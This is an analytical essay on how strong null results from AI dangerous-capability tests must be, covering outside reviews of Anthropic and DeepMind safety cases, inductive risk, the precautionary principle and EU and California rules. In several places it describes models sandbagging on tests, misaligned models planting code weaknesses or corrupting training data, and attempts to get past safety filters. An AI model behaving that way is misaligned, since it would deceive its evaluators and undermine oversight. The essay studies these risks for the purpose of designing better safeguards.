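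The doubt influenced the final rating. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's claims together implied that the risk was very low, but it settled on "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Rounding the risk up is reasonable because nobody has measured e, but readers can't tell how large a hidden flaw the new rating allows for.

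Mowshowitz also questions Anthropic's list of dangers. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting the data that will train later models, and argues that its threat modeling is sufficient. He replies that dealing with the eight listed dangers is little evidence about unlisted ones, because Anthropic knew the list while it prepared its defenses. In the cyber template, this objection would challenge the side-claim that the decomposition is complete. A fairer check would have outsiders propose dangers that Anthropic had not considered, then test whether its existing evidence covered them.

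### What METR made of it

METR published its assessment on October 20. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

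METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on their alignment training and safeguards. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

These judgments are compatible. If the same methods would probably have produced a rating of "low" for more dangerous models too, Anthropic's rating has a likelihood ratio not far below 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind. METR could still think the risk was low if it already had good reason to believe that models of this generation couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan. Most of the reassurance would then come from that belief.

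This kind of reassurance has to be renewed for each stronger model, and capabilities were changing even during the period the report covered. Mowshowitz reports that on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. However, a model that is better at research is not necessarily better at covert action.

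In November METR reviewed another part of the same report, on AI that automates AI research, this time with access to a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer can therefore doubt a developer's null result and still accept its estimate of the risk. Readers told only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss its uncertainty about the finding that Anthropic's own policy depends on.

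### What the reviewers accepted as evidence of inability

DeepMind's reviewers accepted poor test scores as evidence about the tested tasks, but only weak evidence about anything else. They argued that tests of a model's behavior can't justify a high-stakes deployment on their own, however good the tests are. They pointed out that regulators of aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also look at how a company designs and builds its products. The reviewers' method aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the safety case's conclusion. They never gave their own estimate of how likely Gemini 2.5 Pro was to cause severe harm.

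METR did give an overall judgment, and based it mostly on limited capabilities. An overall judgment is more useful to someone who has to decide what to do now, because a model can be safe even if its developer has argued badly. But it is harder to check, because a best guess depends heavily on the judgment of the people making it, while a reader can go through the objections to DeepMind's case one at a time and see whether each holds.

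The difference arises partly because the groups asked different questions. The first group asked whether DeepMind had proved its case. METR asked the same about Anthropic, but also asked whether the conclusion was probably true anyway. On the question they shared, neither group thought the developer's evidence was strong enough to rule out the danger, and both suspected that a dangerous model might have produced much the same results.

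## How much evidence is enough when the stakes are high

METR could call Anthropic's evidence inadequate and still agree that the risk was low. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how low the risk has to be. That depends on what happens if the company is wrong, so the company can't work it out from probability theory alone.

### The cost of each mistake

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument for taking it seriously in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No evidence fully proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt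 buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form.

One objection is that scientists can simply report probabilities and let other people decide. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability is accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct. That reply seems inadequate, since the scientist could give a range and say how unsure she is. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results. The same problem arises in AI risk reports, where a company that is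 unsure whether to call a risk "low" or "very low" has to pick one, and can't pick sensibly without considering which mistake would be worse.

Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that these choices begin long before anyone draws a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers for the original study, again in 1980 for the EPA, and again in 1990 for the paper industry, and got different tumor counts. The seven pathologists in 1990 settled their disagreements by vote.

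A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Calling them all malignant may lead regulators to impose needless costs on industry. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 reading. Normally, researchers could hide which dose each rat had received so that nobody could foresee the effect of a borderline call, but here the pathologists could recognize the higher doses from other liver damage.

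Capability tests also involve borderline judgments, such as which participants' plans in the Active Site trial could have worked. Douglas thinks values bear on which errors to tolerate when the evidence is uncertain, though they cannot show which count of workable plans is correct. A decision-maker who sees only the final count will not know that anyone made such a choice.

### The evidential threshold

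Kaur turns the same idea into a formula. Suppose a developer can either release a model or delay it. Releasing is the better choice if its expected cost is no higher than that of delaying:

P(dangerous) × cost of releasing a dangerous model ≤ P(not dangerous) × cost of a needless delay

Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of a needless delay. Rearranging the inequality shows that the odds of danger after testing must be no higher than 1/L. Those odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the null result must have a likelihood ratio no higher than

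evidential threshold = 1 / (L × prior odds of danger)

If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds of danger are 1 to 1, the threshold is 1/(100 × 1), or 0.01. If the prior odds are 1 to 4, it is 1/(100 × 0.25), or 0.04. Either way, the developer can release the model only once the probability of danger is 1 in 101 or lower, just under 1 percent.

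A test with no false alarms needs a sensitivity of 99 percent to meet the first threshold and 96 percent to meet the second. The test in the first section, with 90 percent sensitivity, meets neither.

| L | Prior chance of danger 50% | 20% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No evidence needed |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |

When the stakes are high enough, more testing may not help. If there is a 10 percent chance that one flaw would hide the danger from every test, the likelihood ratio can never go below 0.1. With prior odds of 1 to 4 and L above 40, no number of null results from those tests could then justify release.

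L is hard to estimate because nobody knows the figures behind it precisely. Suppose a dangerous model would have a 2 percent chance of leading to an attack during a year of use, and the attack would do $1 trillion in damage. The expected cost of releasing the model for that year is $20 billion. If a needless delay would cost $200 million, L is 100, but if it would cost $2 billion, L is 10. Two people who disagree about a release can still use the formula to find out whether they disagree about the test, the prior odds or the costs.

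How much evidence is enough also depends on whose losses go into the formula. A developer loses revenue during a delay, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. If the developer counted only a tenth of that harm, its L would drop from 100 to 10. At prior odds of 1 to 4, it would accept a null result with a ratio of 0.4, while the public would need a ratio of 0.04.

People who follow the usual 95 percent standard are implicitly choosing an L. If a dangerous model would pass a test 5 percent of the time and a harmless one always would, a pass has a ratio of 0.05. At even prior odds, that justifies release only if L is 20 or less. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's admission that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

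Developers usually have a third option, which is to release the model with stronger safeguards. To decide whether to leave these off, they should compare the harm the stronger safeguards would prevent with the loss from using them needlessly. Suppose they would prevent 90 percent of the harm and, if unneeded, cause a tenth of the loss that a delay would. If L is 100 for the delay, it is 900 for the stronger safeguards, and at prior odds of 1 to 4 the threshold for releasing without them is about 0.004. A null result can therefore be far too weak to justify release with ordinary safeguards but strong enough to justify release with stronger ones.

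### The precautionary principle

Regulators rarely have good numbers for a formula like this. Many turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting on a possible harm before the science is certain.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is a modest rule because it removes only one excuse for inaction, and only when the threat is serious and the measure is worth its cost.

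The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) says regulators should identify a possible harm and evaluate the science as fully as they can before invoking the principle. If the risk remains too uncertain, politicians decide how much of it society should accept. Their response can range from a research project to a ban, but it should be proportionate, consistent with how they treat similar risks, and open to review as the science improves. They should also weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and not aim for zero risk.

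In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled on a challenge by the United States and Canada to European governments' ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. It accepted that governments often act cautiously when lives are at stake, that they may sometimes rely on a respected minority of scientists, and that they need not show that a risk exceeds some minimum size. But it ruled that precaution did not excuse the European governments from basing the ban on a risk assessment. Science can never prove that a substance will not cause harm, and the Appellate Body did not count this theoretical doubt as a risk to assess.

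The European evidence failed because it was too general. Some studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but they did not examine the residues left in meat. The studies that examined those residues found the hormones safe to use if farmers followed good practice. One expert, George Lucier, estimated that the meat would give breast cancer to one woman in a million. But he had not done research on the residues, and the Appellate Body did not think his opinion outweighed the studies.

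There was hardly any evidence on either side about a hormone called MGA. The United States and Canada declined to submit the safety assessments they knew of, saying the material was confidential, and the ban failed for MGA too. Requiring specific evidence is reasonable when regulators can get it, but much harder to defend when the only people who have it can keep it private, as AI developers often can.

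### Who has to prove what

The Rio rule permits action under uncertainty but does not require a producer to prove that a product is safe. A stronger version does require that proof. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists declared at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, that the proponent of a risky activity should bear the burden of proof. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* says the strong version is also not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

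The Rio version of the precautionary principle lets a regulator order a cheap safeguard even if tests have found no danger, provided there is still good reason to suspect one. The Wingspread version requires the company to produce a null result good enough to establish safety, and a poor test does not meet that burden. European law already places this burden on producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives, and REACH applies a similar rule to chemicals. But the European Commission concluded that shifting the burden to producers "cannot be made a general rule". EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that regulators have to consider it case by case.

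In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation creates risks too, so a rule against creating risks forbids both regulating and doing nothing. Strict drug testing, for example, keeps some harmful drugs off the market, but patients may die while they wait for a good one. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They notice losses more than missed benefits, assume that nature is harmless, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind, often without asking how likely those dangers are.

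AI has the same problem. A model that can find software flaws can help criminals break into hospital computer systems, but it can also help hospitals fix the flaws first. Someone who demands proof that releasing the model is safe could equally demand proof that withholding it is safe.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel thinks earlier writers had not answered this objection adequately. According to a review of the book, his solution gives each version of the principle three parts: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution to take. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same version of the principle, applied to the precaution itself, would not recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the consistent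 precautions.

One possible rule is "if there is plausible scientific evidence that something could cause mass deaths, restrict it". Filters that stop a model from answering questions about weaponizing viruses pass the consistency test under this rule, because nobody has comparable evidence that the filters could cause mass deaths, though they will frustrate some honest biologists. Withholding a model that could help fix flaws in hospital software might fail the test, if leaving those flaws in place could also kill many people. A developer would then need a narrower precaution, such as giving the model first to people who maintain important software. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview.

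Steel's reply answers the charge that precaution contradicts itself, but regulators still have to decide how plausible a harm must be to justify precaution. If almost any story about a possible harm is enough, someone can tell a similar story about the precaution itself, and regulators are paralyzed again. If they demand strong evidence, they will act too late. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises further problems for Steel and others who would sometimes let precaution override ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

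Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, more directly defends putting the burden of proof on companies. He argues that the strong principle makes them study the risks of their products before anyone gets hurt, and that it neither demands zero risk nor ignores trade-offs. His argument is persuasive when applied to AI developers, who know the most about their models and can test them most cheaply. But a regulator who puts the burden on developers still has to say what evidence would meet it, because otherwise a cautious regulator could reject any evidence and a lenient one could accept a weak test.

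### How often is precaution a false alarm?

If most precautions turned out to be needless, regulators would have reason to ask for stronger evidence of danger before acting. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), written for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that people had cited as false alarms and concluded that only four were: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and the corn disease southern leaf blight. In many of the others, the danger was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or regulators had never acted on the alarm.

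A single false alarm can still do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

The review's figure of 4 in 88 is a poor estimate of the false-alarm rate. Hansen and Tickner started with cases that critics of regulation had complained about, which are not a random sample of precautions. Cases in which the science is still unsettled may turn out to be false alarms. The review would also miss any useful product that a company abandoned because it expected regulators to object, which is the kind of loss that Sunstein accuses people of overlooking. The review does show that many well-known stories of needless regulation are wrong or unproven, but it can't provide the prior odds that a particular chemical or AI model is dangerous.

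### Two precautionary releases in 2025

AI companies made their first prominent precautionary decisions of this kind in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which included tighter security against model theft and filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold for these protections. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. In one small trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

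In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both decisions were closer to the Rio rule than to the Wingspread one. Each company added safeguards instead of holding its model back until it could prove the model harmless. The safeguards were a small burden compared with a delay, and even a small remaining chance of danger is enough to justify a small burden. Filters also block legitimate questions, but that harm was small next to the harm they might prevent.

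The decisions also changed what each company had to prove. Once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, whether the model sandbagged on the biology tests matters much less than whether the filters stop people determined to get around them, and showing that the filters work requires different evidence. The developer also has less reason to find out whether the model really crossed the threshold, so it learns less about how well its tests work.

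Anthropic's policy at the time required this kind of precaution. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. The policy it adopted in February 2026 gives a larger role to risk reports, in which Anthropic argues for its assessment of the overall risk. On biological risks, the company still acts before it is certain, as it did when it applied wider safeguards to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

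It has been less cautious about automated research. Under the old rule, doubts as serious as METR's should have been enough for it to treat the July models as if they had crossed the early warning threshold. A company probably finds it easier to add a filter as a precaution than to slow its own research.

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before the company releases any model at the High level. The company continues to "treat" models as High, as it did with all three GPT-5.6 models. That wording lets OpenAI apply safeguards without settling whether a model has the capability, but readers can't tell whether the tests found the capability or only failed to rule it out.

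### The argument over "evidence-based AI policy"

Governments face the same choice with less information, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

In 2025 researchers disagreed about what this meant for lawmakers who wanted "evidence-based AI policy". Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that if governments demand too much evidence before they regulate, they will systematically neglect some risks. They pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They argued that AI regulation should first help people find and study the risks, and they listed 15 goals for doing so.

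Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended the phrase in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*. They wanted policy to rest on scientific evidence and governments to help produce it, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and by protecting outside researchers who examine them.

The two groups therefore disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Both wanted laws that would reveal more evidence, and they differed mainly over how much danger governments should tolerate in the meantime. Casper and colleagues seem to be right that a high standard of evidence is unfair when one side controls the evidence, as chemical companies did under the 1976 US law. But their argument is stronger for rules that make companies test and disclose, which cost little if the danger turns out to be small, than for expensive restrictions, which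 could do considerable harm if mistaken.

California took a less demanding approach with SB 53, enacted in September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It does not specify how strong a null result must be before developers can rely on it.

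## Evidentiary standards for AI safety cases

Most rules for advanced AI, including California's, require developers to test their models or disclose their methods, but let developers decide how good a test must be before a null result counts as evidence of safety. The European Union has gone furthest toward specifying that standard.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Developers of such models have to assess and reduce the risks. They can show that they comply by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part of the Code that covers dangerous capabilities.

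Several duties in the Code address ways a dangerous model can pass a test. Developers must elicit at least as much of the model's ability as the attackers they are worried about could, and must minimize the risk of sandbagging. They must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. When deciding whether the risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. They must also tell the EU's AI Office why they consider the risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

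But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin, how sensitive a test, or how strong a null result must be. Sample size and statistical power appear only in the glossary, as examples of how a developer might show that an evaluation is sound. The final estimate of risk can be a single word such as "moderate".

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that developers still decide what counts as an adequate justification. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, which was cautious because a model that refuses may still have the ability. Under the Code, evaluators should have the support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower a score, but developers don't have to identify choices like OpenAI's as judgments about which error would be worse.

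The AI Office can now check some of this. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted an AI safety unit of 100.

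### What American states require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on advanced AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws can make a developer's reasoning easier to examine, but disclosure alone doesn't make a weak null result stronger. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, finds no substantive standard in California that a model must meet before release.

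California has also passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 lets the state credential organizations that verify AI safety, but developers don't have to use them. If someone sues a developer, an audit is relevant to liability but doesn't settle it. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029 and to meet standards of independence and reporting.

California may adopt stricter rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to make recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on auditors who work inside AI companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state. However, a draft bill that two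 House members released in June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur's 22-field reporting template is the most detailed proposal about null results. A developer would complete it for each type of harm before using a null result in a safety case. The fields include the number of independent trials, the upper bound, the test's sensitivity on a positive control, the likelihood ratio, and the evidential threshold with the costs and prior odds behind it. The developer would then state the strongest claim that the test supports.

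Much of this information is missing from current reports. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. It came from Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can calculate that about 1.2 percent of the prompts led to such a response, but not how often a user would receive one.

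The template is designed for one source of evidence at a time. It has no field for stating whether the harm requires the tested skill or when the result expires. Kaur also leaves open how to combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case.

### Eight proposed standards

The eight standards below draw on the evidence in the earlier sections, and no regulator has issued them. To illustrate how they would work, we use an invented case in which a company wants to release a hosted model, which people use through the company's servers. Before testing, the company estimates a 20 percent chance that the model could let untrained criminals take over business networks. In this example, releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay.

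A safety case should make a numerical claim, because nobody can test whether a model gives "meaningful" help until someone says how much help is meaningful. The company claims that, with $500 of computing per attempt and no safeguards, its model would take over fewer than 5 percent of mid-sized business networks. It chose 5 percent because it estimates that untrained criminals already succeed about that often with tools they can buy.

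The proxy task should test a skill that the harm requires, because otherwise a model could fail the task and still cause the harm. The company rejected a test of finding unknown software flaws because criminals can also get in with stolen passwords. Every attack in its threat model requires getting from an employee's computer to the central server, so the company starts the model on an employee's computer in a simulated network, with no active defenders, and asks it to take control of the server.

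Developers should measure a test's sensitivity on positive controls, because otherwise nobody can tell how much evidence a null result provides. The company asks testers to find this ability in models known to have it, including some that have learned to hide it. If the testers find it in 14 out of 14 models, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the test's sensitivity is at least 80 percent. As in the heart-rhythm studies, the controls should be only slightly above the relevant threshold, here 5 percent.

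The company should report an upper bound on its model's success rate instead of "no evidence found", which would be equally true after one failed attempt or a thousand. The model fails its single attempt on each of 60 varied networks, so the upper bound is 4.9 percent at 95 percent confidence. This bound accounts only for chance, so the company also has to report the test's sensitivity, its probability of detecting the capability if the model has it.

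A safety case should allow for a flaw shared by all the tests, because extra tests can't correct it. The company runs a second test, in which it trains the model on demonstrations of similar attacks and then tests it on 60 new networks. This test also has 80 percent sensitivity. This example assumes that harmless models never succeed, so neither test gives false alarms. Both tests use the same software to connect the model to the networks, and the company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a fault in this software, or sandbagging, would make both tests miss a dangerous model.

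The company should base the evidential threshold on the stakes and fix it before testing, so that it can't lower the standard after seeing the results. If the prior odds are 1 to 4 and one kind of error is 100 times as harmful as the other, the threshold is 0.04. The company gives this figure and its reasoning to an outside body before the first attempt.

Every null result should have an expiry date and a list of events that trigger an earlier retest, because attackers' tools improve. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case is valid and why. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular tests would not reach the danger level. A jump in capability like Mythos Preview's could make such an assumption false.

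The invented company's result expires after six months, which is also how often the EU Code generally requires developers to update the report on their most capable models. New tools, further training or a serious incident would trigger an earlier retest, as they can under the Code. A large drop in the price of computing would also trigger one. The company allowed $2,000 per attempt in its tests, four times what it expects criminals to spend, so if the price fell by three-quarters, criminals could afford as much computing as the tests used.

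Outside reviewers should examine the tests and the argument, because they may notice flaws that the developer's own tests share. The Code requires independent evaluators unless a developer can't find qualified ones or the model is about as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". Developers may disregard minor increases in capability when making this comparison. This could allow the gradual drift that drug regulators call biocreep, although the reference model must either have been on the market before the Code or have completed a full risk assessment.

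The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system the AI Office is developing to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Office will hold a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's models, staff and documents, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*. Access now depends largely on the company. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators a few days later.

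The table shows how far the Code and Kaur's template already cover the eight standards.

| Proposed standard | EU Code | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| Claim with a number | Measurable risk levels, but the final estimate can be a word | Yes |
| Proxy that the harm requires | Suggests recording how the test differs from real conditions | Asks only for the threat model |
| Sensitivity on a positive control | No | Yes |
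| Upper bound | No | Yes |
| Allowance for a shared flaw | Partly, through the safety margin | Only for similar prompts |
| Evidential threshold fixed beforehand | Developers set their own criteria | Yes, if they also preregister it |
| Expiry date and triggers | Yes | No |
| Outside review | Yes, with exceptions | Recommended separately |

### When two null results are enough and when ten are not

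The hypothetical model fails both dangerous-capability tests. If the tests could not share a flaw, the likelihood ratio would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, which just reaches the threshold. The chance that the model is dangerous would drop from 20 percent to about 1 percent, and the company could release it with ordinary safeguards.

If there is a 10 percent chance that the tests share a flaw, the ratio is 0.136, and adding more tests of the same kind would never lower it to 0.04.

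The company could look for evidence that doesn't share the flaw. Suppose an outside team builds its own networks and software, and its test also has 80 percent sensitivity. If that test has its own 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw, independent of the first, a null result from it has a ratio of 0.28. Multiplying this by the 0.136 from the company's two tests gives about 0.038, which is just enough.

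The company could also make the shared flaw less likely. Human experts could attack the practice networks through the same software, which would show whether it was blocking attacks that should work. This wouldn't rule out sandbagging, so the company would need separate evidence about sandbagging. If the company could justify cutting the chance of a shared flaw to 3 percent, a third null result of the same kind would bring the ratio to about 0.038.

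If neither approach works, the company can add safeguards. Suppose filters and monitoring would prevent three-quarters of the harm and barely inconvenience honest users. Releasing a dangerous model would then be 25 times as bad as a needless delay, which raises the threshold to 0.16, and the two null results the company already has would be enough. But the company would have to show that the safeguards work. If it hires people to get past them and nobody succeeds, that is another null result, and it also needs a positive control, such as a deliberately weakened filter that the same people should be able to get past.

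### "Not adequately tested" as a separate verdict

A safety case should give one of four verdicts on each capability: found, ruled out, not ruled out, or not adequately tested. "Not ruled out" means that sound tests found nothing, but the evidence fell short of the threshold for ruling the capability out, as in the hypothetical case once the shared flaw is included. "Not adequately tested" means that nobody can work out a useful likelihood ratio, perhaps because the company tested a weaker version of the model or never measured the tests' sensitivity. The estimate then stays at 20 percent, no matter how many attempts failed.

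Toxicologists similarly distinguish "no evidence" from "inadequate study". For AI, a finding of "not adequately tested" must have consequences at least as strict as those of "not ruled out". Otherwise, a company that expected a bad result would have a reason to run a poor test, much as the 1976 US chemicals law gave companies a reason not to test at all.

### Grading by severity and reversibility

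The standards should be stricter when the harm would be worse or when the company couldn't undo a mistake. In the table, the prior stays at 20 percent and the sensitivity at 80 percent, but the way the company releases the model varies. The cost ratios are illustrative.

| Release | Cost of a dangerous release, compared with a needless delay | Evidential threshold | Null results needed with no shared flaw | With a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
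|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 20 times | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hosted model | 100 times | 0.04 | 2 | No number is enough |
| Open weights | 500 times | 0.008 | 3 | No number is enough |

A company can't recall open weights or stop people from removing the model's safeguards, so adding filters is much less useful than it is for a hosted model. Putting an expiry date on the test results doesn't help much either, since a failed retest comes too late to withdraw the model. The tests done before release therefore have to allow for years of improvements in tools and training.

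Severity changes the threshold in the same way. If the model could shut down hospitals instead of ordinary businesses, and the harm were ten times as great, the threshold for a hosted release would be 0.004. The company would need four null results even if the tests shared no flaw.

Internal use is not always the safest option. The figures in the table concern criminals, who would have no access to an internal model, but a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company. DeepMind's outside reviewers graded its safety case by the severity of the harm, how widely the company would use the model, and how easily people could control it, following a method from the car industry. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. If it meant all of Google, internal use might need a standard as strict as the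 one for a hosted model.

### Objections to the standards

Developers will object to the time and expense these standards require. Reporting an upper bound is cheap because a company already has most of the data, but positive controls, varied networks and outside teams are expensive. In the invented case, 120 attempts would use at most $240,000 of computing, and building the networks would probably cost far more. Stopping early when the results are clear could save some of the attempts, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi showed. But testing also lets the company avoid a longer delay, because with a 20 percent chance of danger and these stakes, it couldn't justify releasing the model untested with ordinary safeguards. If the two tests shared no flaw, they would have about an 81 percent chance of clearing the model.

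A more serious objection is that the numbers look more precise than they are. The 10 percent chance of a shared flaw and the 20 percent prior are both guesses. Kaur admits that even using a positive control assumes that it resembles the model under test. Companies should therefore give ranges and check whether the decision changes within them. If the chance of a shared flaw could be anywhere from 2 to 20 percent, three null results have a ratio between about 0.03 and 0.21. The threshold of 0.04 lies inside that range, so the verdict should be "not ruled out". A company that uses only words makes the same guesses, but nobody else can see them or tell which one the decision depends on.

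Companies could also game the standards by choosing positive controls that are easy to detect, defining the claim narrowly, or running many tests and publishing only the clean ones. Outsiders should therefore choose some of the controls and keep them secret, and companies should register every test before running it. Kaur also wants independent bodies to hold test material that developers never see. Regulators should set the cost ratio, because companies have an incentive to leave out harm to other people.

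Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make judgment calls, and require developers to explain each choice. The AI Office could then see whether one developer's choices were consistently more lenient than other developers'. This would make cheating harder to pass off as a technical decision, though it would not stop a developer determined to cheat.

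Finally, some thresholds may be impossible to meet. The hypothetical company assumed that its two tests miss dangerous models for unrelated reasons. To show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that the two tests together miss no more than 4 percent of dangerous models, it would need 74 control models, each caught by at least one test. Few companies could find that many. For very rare harms, Kaur wants developers to state that null results can't establish safety at any feasible scale, and to name the other evidence they rely on.

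This standard would sometimes prevent a company from releasing open weights, and critics could fairly call that a ban. It usually wouldn't block a hosted model, because the company can add safeguards or limit access to vetted users. The effect on open weights would vary, since a weaker model starts with lower prior odds of being dangerous. If the chance of danger were 1 percent instead of 20, the threshold for releasing the weights would be about 0.2, and two null results would meet it even with a 10 percent chance of a shared flaw. At 20 percent, the company would have to find much better evidence or keep the model on its own servers.
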